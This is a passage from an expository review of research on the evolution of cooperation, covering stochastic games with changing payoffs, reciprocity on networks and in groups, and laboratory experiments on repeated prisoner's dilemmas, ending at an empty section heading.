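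The two sides therefore agree about when selection favours cooperators in the donation game, but disagree about whether kin selection is the better explanation and how general it is. Fletcher and Doebeli describe such rival theories as different "fitness accounting techniques" for similar situations, which fits this case well. Researchers have also used each method to answer questions that the other left open. Lehmann and colleagues allowed several individuals to live at each site and to help others at any distance, but they assumed that all sites were alike, which the method based on meeting times does not require.

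### Limits of the theory

Wang and colleagues list three conditions for the exact results: selection must be weak, one type must eventually take over, and the model must be simple. They show why selection strength matters on a grid of 10,000 players under death-birth updating. At a selection strength of β = 0.01, the population behaved much as it would under random drift, and one type soon took over. At β = 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexisted in shifting patterns like those in Nowak and May's simulations, a state that a fixation probability describes poorly.

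Conclusions about what selection "never" favours also depend on the assumption of weak selection. With Nowak and May's payoffs, weak-selection theory predicts that cooperators have no advantage under pairwise comparison on a grid if the temptation to defect is above 1. But cooperators survived at temptations slightly above 1 in the four-neighbour simulations, which used stronger selection. Allen and colleagues found that their thresholds were highly accurate for fitness costs of up to 2.5%, the cost measured in an experiment on a cooperative behaviour in yeast. For selection of arbitrary strength, no general method is efficient unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

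A model can become too complicated if payoffs depend on combinations of players, because the theory then requires meeting times for three or more walkers at once. It can also become too complicated if a new feature alters how strategies spread even without selection, because theorists then have to derive the condition from scratch. Wang and colleagues add that the mathematics describes local arrangements but not large-scale patterns in space and time.

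Their last concern is the computation required. The number of equations grows with the square of the population size, and they report that solving them for about 1,000 individuals exceeds the memory of a personal laptop, which can easily simulate 160,000. This seems too pessimistic for approximate solutions. Allen and colleagues used a fast approximate solver on a 2011 laptop and needed 12 seconds for a network of 1,000 individuals with four neighbours on average. Larger networks take longer, and the time is harder to predict. On a computing cluster, the Facebook network of about 4,000 people took 25 minutes, while a network of scientific co-authors of almost the same size took 23 hours.

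## Models that add changing payoffs or population structure to repetition

Most models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma keep the payoffs the same in every round and let any two members of the population meet. Most network models restrict players to their neighbours but give them no memory. Real interactions often fit neither description. Herders who overgraze a pasture have less to share the following year, and people usually deal repeatedly with a limited group of others.

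### Games that change with the players' moves

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Such a game has a set of states, each with its own payoffs. A transition rule gives the probability of each state in the next round, based on the current state and the players' moves. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) examines how simple strategies evolve in these games. Earlier theory had mostly assumed rational players who could use strategies of any complexity. The paper's main example has two donation games with the same cost c but different benefits, b₁ > b₂. Players enter game 1 after mutual cooperation and game 2 after any defection. In a simulated population of 100, players used memory-one strategies, made the wrong move 0.1% of the time, and tended to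 copy more successful players.

With b₁ = 2, b₂ = 1.2 and c = 1, the population soon cooperated almost fully. When players played only game 1 or only game 2, they mostly defected.

### When win-stay, lose-shift is stable

Cooperation in these simulations depended on win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which in a constant game resists defectors only if b ≥ 2c. Take b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1, so that neither game meets this condition. Suppose that two WSLS players are cooperating and one of them considers defecting once. Both would then defect in the next round and cooperate again in the one after that. The possible payoffs to that player are:

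| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps cooperating** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| **Defects, always game 1** | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| **Defects, game changes** | 1.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

In the constant game, a player gains 0.2 points by defecting. When the game can change, the players resume cooperation in game 2, where cooperation is worth 0.5 points less, so the defector loses 0.3 points overall. Hilbe and colleagues write that defectors lose twice in this way, because their partners cooperate less and both players move to a less valuable game.

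In general, defecting does not pay if 3(b₁ − c) ≥ b₁ + (b₂ − c), or

2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

In the example, the left-hand side is 2.3 and the right-hand side is 2. An unconditional defector (ALLD) does no better than a player who defects once. Against WSLS, it receives help every second round, always in game 2, and averages 0.65 points per round, while WSLS players average 0.8 against each other.

If the match continues with probability w, later rounds count for less, and the same comparison gives

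w(1 + w)b₁ − w²b₂ ≥ (1 + w)c.

With these payoffs, w has to be at least 0.825, which corresponds to an average of 5.7 rounds.

The advantage of changing payoffs is clearest in very long matches. In shorter ones, with w between 0.9 and 0.99, Hilbe and colleagues found that substantial cooperation evolved even in the two constant games. Most players used a strategy that stops cooperating after any defection, which works as long as matches usually end before anyone makes a mistake. Changing payoffs made the most difference when the benefit b₁ was between about 1.5 and 2.5 times the cost. Below that range the double loss is too small to deter defectors, and above it players cooperate in game 1 anyway.

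Changing payoffs do not help cooperators without repetition. If players meet only once and defection earns a higher payoff than cooperation in both games, cooperators die out.

### Which transition rules help

With two games, there are eight rules under which the last round's moves alone determine the next game. The condition for WSLS depends only on where mutual cooperation and mutual defection lead:

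| After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection | WSLS is stable if | Left-hand side in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | Game 2 | 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c | 2.3 |
| Game 1 | Game 1 | b₁ ≥ 2c | 1.8 |
| Game 2 | Game 2 | b₂ ≥ 2c | 1.3 |
| Game 2 | Game 1 | 2b₂ − b₁ ≥ 2c | 0.8 |

Only the combination in the top row reaches the required value of 2. The game that follows a one-sided defection does not matter, because two WSLS players both defect in that round and earn nothing in either game.

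The simulations agreed with this analysis. Players spent most of their time in game 1 under six of the eight rules, but cooperated most of the time under only two. If mutual defection leads to game 1, the richer game, defectors can remain there, but they gain nothing from its higher benefit.

In one version, mutual cooperation in game 2 returned players to game 1 only with some probability, and average payoffs were highest when that probability was intermediate. A faster return weakens the penalty for defecting, but it also shortens the losses that follow an accidental defection.

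In another version, any defection started a timeout in which nobody earned anything. If b = 3, c = 1 and the timeout lasts two rounds on average, a defector facing an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) earns 3 points every three rounds. Two cooperators each earn 6 points in the same time. A population of unconditional cooperators can then be stable, which is impossible in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

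Hilbe and colleagues also studied a public goods game with four players and five states. Players cooperated 90% of the time when a single defection immediately removed most of the public good's value. They cooperated 77% of the time when the value declined gradually, 68% when the decline was delayed, and 15% when the value stayed high whatever the players did.

Changing payoffs can also make cooperation impossible, however patient the players are. Suppose the first player to defect alone receives b in every later round and the other loses c, whatever either does. Both players then want to defect first, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The folk theorem for repeated games, which guarantees a cooperative equilibrium in long enough matches, therefore does not extend to all stochastic games.

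### Knowing the state of the environment

In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) compared players who knew which game they were in with players who did not, just as a herder may not know how badly a pasture has deteriorated. Informed players could respond differently in each game, which gave them 256 deterministic memory-one strategies instead of 16. The main examples used the payoff parameters b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1, with 100 players and a 1% error rate.

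In one example, any defection in game 1 moved the players to game 2 for one round, after which they returned to game 1 whatever they did. Informed players cooperated, while uninformed players mostly defected. Two uninformed WSLS players resume cooperation two rounds after a defection, when they are back in game 1. The defector therefore never has to cooperate for the lower benefit of game 2, and WSLS again requires b₁ ≥ 2c. Informed players can wait to resume cooperation until they are next in game 2. A player who defects once then earns 2.1 points over four rounds, compared with 3.2 for continued cooperation.

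The result reversed under a slightly different rule, in which players could leave game 2 only when at least one of them cooperated. Both populations cooperated, but the uninformed one did so more often. Ordinary WSLS needs no information about the state to be stable under this rule. In an informed population, strategies that differ from WSLS only in rare situations can spread almost neutrally, and some of them let defectors invade.

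Kleshnina and colleagues then analysed all 64 deterministic rules for two games. When selection was weak, information had no effect on cooperation under 32 rules, increased it under 16 and reduced it under 16. When selection was stronger, information had no effect under 21 rules, increased cooperation under a clear majority of the others and reduced it considerably under only two. Information has no effect under the eight rules from the 2018 paper, because players can work out the current game from the last round's moves.

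Information can be more harmful if recovery depends on chance. When mutual cooperation in game 2 restored game 1 only 20% of the time, uninformed players used WSLS almost all the time. Informed players often switched to a variant that defects after mutual cooperation in game 2, and less cooperative strategies could invade this variant more easily. Information still raised cooperation under most of the 46,656 probabilistic rules tested.

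Players may also be uncertain about each other. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied a strategy in which a player infers how its opponent behaves in each game and then behaves the same way. The strategy resisted many others that respond only to the opponent's last move. In an evolving population, it raised cooperation and became the most successful strategy, but only when tit-for-tat (TFT) was not among its competitors.

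### Changing payoffs on networks

*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* applies the same idea to players who always cooperate or always defect. Each link in a network has its own game. Two linked cooperators play game 1 in the next round, and any other pair plays game 2.

Because the players never change their moves in response to one another, each kind of pair soon settles into one game. The changing games therefore amount to a single fixed game with these payoffs:

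| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = b₁ − c | S = −c |
| **Defect** | T = b₂ | P = 0 |

The only difference from an ordinary donation game with benefit b₁ is that a defector gets b₂ from a cooperator. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, weak selection under death-birth updating favours cooperation over defection if (k + 1)(R − P) > (k − 1)(T − S). Substituting the payoffs gives

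b₁/c > k − k′, where k′ = (k − 1)(b₁ − b₂)/(2c).

If the two games are identical, k′ is zero and the condition is the usual b/c > k. With four neighbours and c = 1, the benefit must then exceed 4. But a benefit of 3 is enough if any defection on a link lowers it to less than about 2.33.

The effect is largest in dense networks. With k = 100, c = 1 and a difference of 1 between the benefits, the threshold falls from 100 to 50.5. The paper calls such differences slight. A difference of 1 is small relative to the benefit, but it equals the cost of cooperating, so a player facing a cooperator earns the same by defecting as by cooperating.

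With changing games, even birth-death and pairwise comparison updating favour cooperation over defection if b₁ − b₂ > 2c, regardless of the number of neighbours. Mutual cooperation then gives a higher payoff than exploiting a cooperator, so the players face a coordination problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Since b₂ must be greater than c, b₁ must also be greater than 3c.

The transitions that matter differ from those in the repeated game. On a network of unconditional players, the game after mutual defection has no effect, because two defectors earn nothing in either game. The game after a one-sided defection is crucial, because it determines how much the defector gains. With k = 100 and a difference of 1, the threshold is 50.5 if one-sided defection leads to game 2 and mutual cooperation to game 1. It rises to 150.5 if these two transitions are reversed. Among WSLS players, the game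 after one-sided defection is irrelevant, but the game after mutual defection matters because they resume cooperation in it.

### Public goods and snowdrift games

Zhang and colleagues extended this analysis to networks of any shape and to other games. Their main criterion was whether a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. In the donation game, changing payoffs again helped cooperation. On a scale-free network with c = 1 and a difference of 1 between the benefits, the threshold for b₁ fell from 9.92 to 6.84. On very large stars whose outer sites are linked in pairs, it fell from 8 to 5.6, and on two large stars joined at their hubs, it fell from 2.5 to 1.92.

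In the snowdrift game, the same kind of change raised the threshold from 1.13 to 1.52 on the first of these star networks and from 0.89 to 1.07 on the joined stars. It also raised the threshold in a two-player public goods game, in which the players split the benefit of each contribution equally.

The payoffs show why the games differ. Moving a cooperator and a defector from game 1 to game 2 changes what they earn as follows:

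| | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Donation game** | unchanged | falls by b₁ − b₂ |
| **Public goods game** | falls by (b₁ − b₂)/2 | falls by (b₁ − b₂)/2 |
| **Snowdrift game** | falls by b₁ − b₂ | falls by b₁ − b₂ |

In the donation game, a cooperator facing a defector receives no benefit, so it loses nothing when the game becomes poorer. In the other two games, it receives part of the benefit it produces, so it loses as much as the defector does. This loss is especially damaging to a new mutant cooperator because most of its neighbours defect.

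The result depends partly on the criterion. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked whether a cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a defector is to take over a population of cooperators, changing payoffs had no effect in the snowdrift game on regular networks. The equal losses of cooperators and defectors cancel out in that comparison.

The finding for public goods games also appears to contradict the 2018 simulations, in which changing payoffs greatly increased cooperation. A likely reason is that players in the 2018 model could respond to defection. A game with lower payoffs adds to the punishment that reciprocal players already impose, whereas unconditional cooperators keep cooperating with defectors and share the loss. Stronger selection does not explain the difference, since the network results persisted when Zhang and colleagues simulated stronger selection.

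Cooperation becomes harder to establish in both the donation game and the snowdrift game when mutual cooperation lowers the cost of cooperating instead of raising the benefit, and a lone cooperator incurs a higher cost.

### Repetition with a little assortment

*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), by Matthijs van Veelen, Julián García and colleagues, combines repetition with population structure while keeping the payoffs fixed. In its model, mutation can produce any strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. With repetition alone, populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection and spent considerably more time defecting. This happened through indirect invasions, in which a neutral mutant spreads and makes it possible for another strategy to invade. With a small amount of assortment added, selection produced high levels of cooperation through strategies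 that respond to their partners.

A calculation with three strategies suggests why a little assortment helps cooperation so much. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and matches last ten rounds on average. Each player meets its own type with probability α and a random member of the population otherwise. A rare TFT player among defectors averages 20α − (1 − α) points per match, while the defectors earn almost nothing. TFT can therefore spread from a single mutant if α is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, whereas unconditional cooperators need α to be above one third.

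The same assortment does much less to prevent the loss of cooperation. In a population of TFT and ALLC, rare defectors gain an advantage once ALLC exceeds about 63% without assortment, or 67% when α is 5%. Among these strategies, a little assortment mainly helps a population move away from defection. The simulations covered far more strategies, and assortment may have prevented cooperation from being lost in other ways.

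### Reciprocity between neighbours

Networks are one source of assortment. *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (1997), by Nakamaru and colleagues, was an early study of tit-for-tat (TFT) and always-defect (ALLD) strategies on a grid, and found that TFT could invade a population of defectors.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, derived general conditions for large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and selection is weak. Each pair of neighbours plays its own repeated game, so a TFT player can cooperate with one neighbour while refusing to help another. With b = 3, c = 1 and four neighbours, their method gives these minimum average numbers of rounds:

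| | Well-mixed | Birth-death or pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT resists rare defectors** | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| **Selection favours a single TFT mutant** | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.24 |
| **TFT gains on ALLD at every frequency** | never | 3 | 1.4 |

Under death-birth updating, the network lowers every requirement. With four neighbours, a benefit of 3 is too small to give unconditional cooperators an advantage, but TFT has an advantage with only slightly more than one round per match.

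Under birth-death and pairwise comparison updating, the network makes it harder for TFT to resist defectors but easier for it to replace them. Both rules strengthen whichever strategy does better when the two are equally common. With these payoffs, ALLD does better in matches of fewer than two rounds and TFT does better in longer ones.

Rare TFT players can have the advantage on a network, but not in a well-mixed population. When matches are very long, the network makes little difference, because TFT then needs only a tiny share of a well-mixed population to succeed.

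These conditions assume that players do not make mistakes. Ohtsuki and Nowak also considered an error rate that rises with the number of neighbours, reasoning that people who deal with many partners at once are more likely to confuse them. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, concluded that reciprocity requires more forgiveness when a player's games with different partners affect one another. Population structure can still be beneficial when players have a larger range of strategies. Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, found that memory-one strategies in spatial populations maintained cooperation even when the temptation to defect was strong.

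### When small groups reduce cooperation

Population structure does not always help reciprocal players. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, divided 120 players into equal-sized groups. Players met only members of their own group and usually copied them, but occasionally copied someone from another group. They could use any of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, and c was 1.

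When b was 1.5, small groups led to more cooperation than a single large population. When b was 3, they led to less, and when b was 6, cooperation was almost complete whatever the group size.

At b = 1.5, small groups help TFT replace defectors. In a group of two, TFT and ALLD earn the same in a long match, so each is equally likely to take over the group. Pairs of TFT players then earn more than pairs of defectors, and players in other groups copy the TFT players. Overall, a TFT mutant has about a 50% chance of replacing a population of defectors, compared with 18% in a single population of 120.

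At b = 3, the single population used WSLS almost all the time, but small groups made WSLS vulnerable to a mutant that cooperates only after mutual defection. In a mixed pair, the mutant earns 1.67 points per round and WSLS earns 0.33, so the mutant usually takes over the pair. In a large population, the mutant competes mainly with WSLS players who earn about 2 points from each other, so selection opposes it. Once the mutant has spread through the small groups, ALLD can replace it.

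Small groups, like assortment, bring similar players together. Unlike the model with a little assortment, this one also makes each player compete with its own partner, as in very small populations.

### Players who predict instead of copying

The network models described so far assume that players copy successful neighbours. Copying can be a mistake, since a neighbour may succeed only because it has more cooperative partners. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2018) replaces copying with prediction. From time to time, each player estimates what it would earn over the next few rounds as a reciprocal cooperator or as a defector, and chooses the better option.

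A reciprocal cooperator in this model treats each neighbour separately. It cooperates with neighbours who cooperate and stops playing with any who exploit it. While it abstains, neither player earns anything from that link. After a few rounds it tries again, in case the neighbour has changed strategy.

If players reconsider their strategies every 20 rounds on average, and cooperators wait about as long before trying again, the paper's formula implies that a lasting defector exploits a lasting cooperator in about 20% of rounds. With c = 1, a player with one cooperative neighbour out of four earns b − 1 from that neighbour by cooperating and loses about 0.2 to each of the other three, while defecting earns about 0.2b. For a player who looks far enough ahead, cooperation gives the higher payoff if b is above about 2.03. With two cooperative neighbours, the threshold falls to 1.51.

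Cooperation requires both reciprocity and foresight. Players always defect if they consider only the next round or if their neighbours never refuse to play with defectors. Players who look further ahead need a smaller benefit to cooperate. Above a threshold that depends on the network, cooperation spreads from any two neighbouring cooperators to everyone.

A single cooperator can also start the process if one of its neighbours reconsiders before the cooperator does. With k neighbours, this happens with probability of about 1 − 1/(k + 1), or 80% with four neighbours. Well-connected players are therefore good starting points. Dercole and colleagues tested placing the first cooperators at the hubs in simulations of 1,000 players. Hubs that begin as defectors make it harder for cooperation to spread, because a player with many defecting neighbours needs a much larger benefit before cooperation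 becomes advantageous.

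## Laboratory experiments on repeated games

Economists have tested the theory of direct reciprocity by paying volunteers, mostly university students, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma through computers. The players bring habits and expectations from outside the laboratory and revise them over a session of an hour or two, so the experiments measure how people learn the game rather than how strategies evolve over generations.

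### A random end in place of an infinite game

No experiment can last forever, so researchers end each match at random. After every round, the computer continues the match with a known probability w, and otherwise pairs the subjects with new partners. Subjects earn the sum of their payoffs from all rounds. If they care only about their expected earnings, they should play as they would in an infinite game in which each round counts w times as much as the one before. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978.

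Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, discuss several doubts about using random endings to study such games. Subjects might misjudge how long matches last, but in one experiment they guessed 1.96 rounds on average when the true figure was 2, and 3.81 when it was 4. Subjects might also reason backward from the fact that the session must end at some point. However, cooperation collapses at the end of matches of known length but not when the end is random.

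A third worry is that subjects who meet many partners in one room may treat the whole session as a single long game. Some experiments rule this out with "turnpike" matching, in which subjects cannot influence, even indirectly, anyone they will meet later. First-round cooperation is about the same with and without turnpike matching.

### Learning over many matches

In the earliest experiments, subjects played only one match under each set of conditions, against an opponent following a fixed strategy. Roth and Murnighan found that the continuation probability w had little effect on cooperation. Later experiments let subjects play many matches under the same conditions, and Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers reporting such experiments. The data cover 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices.

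From these data they estimated how w affects cooperation in the first round of a match, before partners can respond to each other. They then applied the estimates to Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, which are equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1:

| First-round cooperation | w = 0.105 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Roth and Murnighan's subjects** | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| **Later experiments, 1st match (fitted)** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
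| **Later experiments, 7th match (fitted)** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Later experiments, 15th match (fitted)** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the continuation probability, w. As they gain experience, they cooperate more in long matches and less in short ones, so an experiment that stops after one match misses most of the effect. The figures for w = 0.105 are less certain than the rest, because the pooled experiments used either single rounds or a w of at least 0.5.

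Luck affects what people learn. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a match if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if the previous match had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. Neither experience is much help in predicting the next match, which is usually with someone else and has the same chance of continuing. Two groups playing under the same rules can therefore develop different habits.

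About 73% of the subjects came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

### Why a possible equilibrium is not enough

In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium of the donation game when w exceeds c/b. Across all games in the pooled data, subjects in their seventh match cooperated in the first round 49% of the time when cooperation could be an equilibrium and 14% of the time when it could not. The 49% is an average over treatments with very different results, including some in which almost everyone defected.

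The condition for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium assumes that the partner will reciprocate. Real players cannot be sure of this, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets the sucker's payoff S in the first round. Economists call this doubt about what the other player will do "strategic uncertainty". It explains why S affects how often people cooperate, even though S does not appear in the equilibrium condition.

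To measure it, Dal Bó and Fréchette reduce the choice to always defect (ALLD) or Grim, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Grim scores the same as tit-for-tat (TFT) against itself and against ALLD, so the condition for TFT also applies here. Grim earns more than ALLD if the chance that the partner uses it exceeds c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)). This threshold, which earlier gave the share of TFT players needed to invade a population of defectors, is now the probability a player must assign to a stranger using Grim. Cooperation is called risk-dominant if Grim is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to use either strategy, so the threshold must be at most one half. With b = 3 and c = 1, risk dominance requires a w of at least 1/2, while cooperation can be an equilibrium from a w of 1/3.

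An earlier experiment illustrates the difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 matches each. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with three values of R and two of w. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of subjects playing ALLD late in the session:

| R | w | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Confidence required | Share playing ALLD |
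|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | No | – | 91% |
| 32 | 3/4 | Yes | 81% | 66% |
| 40 | 1/2 | Yes | 72% | 76% |
| 48 | 1/2 | Yes | 38% | 49% |
| 40 | 3/4 | Yes | 27% | 11% |
| 48 | 3/4 | Yes | 16% | 0% |

Most subjects defected in the second and third rows, even though cooperation could have been an equilibrium. Risk dominance predicts cooperation better, but about half of subjects still defected in the fourth row, where cooperation was risk dominant. Most subjects cooperated only when cooperating was worthwhile even with little confidence in the other player.

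In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players while keeping constant the minimum w at which cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation fell as groups grew, as one would expect if people worry that someone else won't cooperate.

### Which strategies people use

Choices reveal only part of a strategy. If two people cooperate throughout a match, each could be using TFT, Grim or unconditional cooperation (ALLC). Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore start with a list of candidate strategies and assume that each subject follows one of them, with occasional mistakes. They find the mix of strategies that makes all the observed choices most likely. If the list omits a popular strategy, the method attributes most of its users to a similar one.

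Most subjects used ALLD, Grim or TFT in 15 of the 17 treatments that the 2016 survey compares. Experiments that asked subjects to write down a strategy gave similar results. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which often wins in simulated evolution, never had a sizeable share. It requires cooperating right after both players have defected, which few people seem to find natural.

It is less clear that people have such rules in mind. David Cooper and John Kagel had two-person teams discuss their moves and found that the strategies they discussed did not match the statistical estimates, because the teams improvised. The teams also learned to cooperate faster than individuals did, mainly by cooperating first in the hope that their opponents would follow. The estimated shares are probably best read as a summary of people's behavior rather than their reasoning.

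### How errors change play

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which matches continued after each round with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Subjects knew when their own move had been reversed but saw only their partner's final move, so they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

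When b was 1.5 times c, ALLD was the only equilibrium and subjects cooperated in 32% of rounds. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, they cooperated in 49%, 61% and 59%. Risk dominance predicted cooperation less accurately here than in games without errors. It predicted that the largest increase would come between ratios of 2 and 2.5, but it came between 1.5 and 2.

Further treatments at a ratio of 4 varied the error rate:

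| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Errors made people slower to retaliate and more willing to return to cooperation. Many subjects said they had attributed a first defection to chance. The most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and versions of Grim that defect permanently only after two or three rounds with a defection.

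About two thirds of subjects used strategies that look back more than one round, compared with roughly a quarter in experiments without errors. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which forgives at random, can produce similar behaviour with less memory, but Fudenberg and colleagues found that it accounted for only a minority of the leniency. They found no one using WSLS, even at a ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium. Simulations restricted to memory-one strategies therefore leave out much of what people do when mistakes are possible.

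The subjects had not reached an equilibrium by the end of the session. For instance, a player who alternates between defection and cooperation can exploit tit-for-two-tats. At a ratio of 4, 23% of subjects seemed to play ALLD, although cooperative strategies earned more. Such low earners would become rarer in a model of selection, but in a 90-minute session they can keep playing the same way until the end.

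FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a successful replication of the original result in 2016. A later experiment by Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) suggests that leniency can also make up for poor information. Players received unreliable signals of each other's moves. In one treatment the two players' signals were correlated, which in theory makes cooperation easier to sustain. Many subjects used the correlation, but they cooperated no more than subjects with independent signals, who were more lenient.

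Generosity could be another reason for giving a partner the benefit of the doubt. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) tested this in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, using data on 278 of the same subjects, who had also divided $6 between themselves and a stranger. Those who gave more also cooperated more, but only at the ratio of 1.5, where cooperation was not an equilibrium. At higher ratios, giving predicted neither cooperation nor leniency, and most subjects said they had cooperated mainly to increase their own long-term earnings.

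### Playing against a known robot

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) tested whether people play well once they know their partner's strategy, as they would if strategic uncertainty were the only obstacle. Subjects were told that they were playing a computer that used Grim, and what it would do. Mutual cooperation paid 75 points, mutual defection 30, defecting against a cooperator 120 and cooperating against a defector 15. With these payoffs, the best plan is to cooperate throughout if w is above 1/2 and to defect throughout if it is below.

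A hundred students and 149 online workers each played 24 matches, with w ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. Only two students and one worker made the best choice in all 48 decisions, and only about a tenth of each group did so in at least 42. In further in-person sessions in 2025, with mostly longer matches, 3% of subjects played perfectly.

The students did understand that w matters. Their rate of first-round cooperation rose from 10% at w = 0.1 to 76% at w = 0.7. For people playing each other, estimates from the pooled data imply a smaller rise, from 16% to 63%, even after 25 matches. Certainty about the partner thus seems to make subjects respond more strongly to w, but it does not eliminate their mistakes.

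Some mistakes lost subjects few points. More than half of the subjects opened with cooperation at w = 0.4, where always cooperating earns 125 points on average, not far below the 140 from always defecting. It is harder to explain why about half of the subjects cooperated at least once after they had already defected. This could only lose them points, because Grim never cooperates again once its opponent has defected.

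Many subjects also cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently guessing that the match was about to end. This "end-timing", as Duffy and colleagues call it, became more common with experience. It cannot be the best plan when w is constant, because the expected future after each round is the same as at the start. Between two people, the same move would look like a betrayal or a deliberate strategy, so some defections in other experiments may also be guesses about when the match will end.

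### Matches of known length

When everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction predicts defection from the start. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn this. In some, subjects defected earlier as they gained experience, and in others later. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five of these studies and ran a new experiment with up to 30 matches per subject. Matches lasted four or eight rounds, and the payoffs were either "easy" or "difficult". The difficult version had a larger temptation payoff and a worse sucker's payoff.

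In the eight-round easy game, cooperation in the first round rose to about 90% over the session, while cooperation in the last round fell towards zero. Embrey and colleagues explain both trends by the spread of threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the partner does, up to a chosen round, and then defects for the rest of the match. Beginners often switched between cooperating and defecting. As they learned to cooperate steadily until their chosen round, early defections became rarer.

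But once both players use thresholds, the best reply to someone who will defect from round five is to defect from round four. Among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first round, the most common round for it to break down became earlier by about one round for every ten matches. Selection erodes cooperation in the same way, by favoring mutants that each defect one round sooner. The earlier studies had seemed to conflict because learning to use thresholds and learning to defect sooner have opposite effects on average cooperation, and the speed of each depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds.

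Thirty matches were too few to show how far cooperation would eventually fall, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated further play. In the eight-round easy game, some cooperation remained after 1,000 matches, though it was still declining. In the other three games, it soon fell below 10%. These simulations extrapolate from one session per person and use a fixed list of strategies, so they give only a rough idea of how a lasting community would behave.

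The experiment also suggests that people cooperate more in longer matches mainly because cooperation is more valuable in them. A common alternative explanation is that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. To test this, Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that a cooperator needed the same confidence in the partner in the four-round easy game as in the eight-round difficult one. First-round cooperation was similar in both, mostly between 40% and 60%, although the eight-round game required twice as many steps of reasoning.

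### Payoffs that change during a match

Some experiments resemble the stochastic games in which Hilbe and colleagues simulated evolution. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015) adds a second state, with its own payoffs, to a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ends at random. Subjects considered both the current state and their partner's recent moves. When each player's choices strongly affected both the other's present payoffs and the next state, most pairs reached the efficient outcome by responding to past play. When the researchers removed either effect, more subjects based their choices only on the current state. This fits the simulations, in which a change of game deterred defectors because it added to their partners' response.

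People do not follow the theory closely. In Andrew Kloosterman's *Cooperation in stochastic games*, first circulated in 2018, experienced subjects cooperated more when beliefs about the future made cooperation sustainable, but they also kept cooperating after cooperation could no longer be part of an equilibrium.

Chance in the payoffs can do more harm to cooperation. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* compares an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with one in which players' choices alter only the probability of a loss, and reports that people cooperated much less in the second game. They reacted to whether they had suffered a loss as well as to what the other player had done, so bad luck could undermine cooperation even when the other player had cooperated.

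## Laboratory experiments on networks

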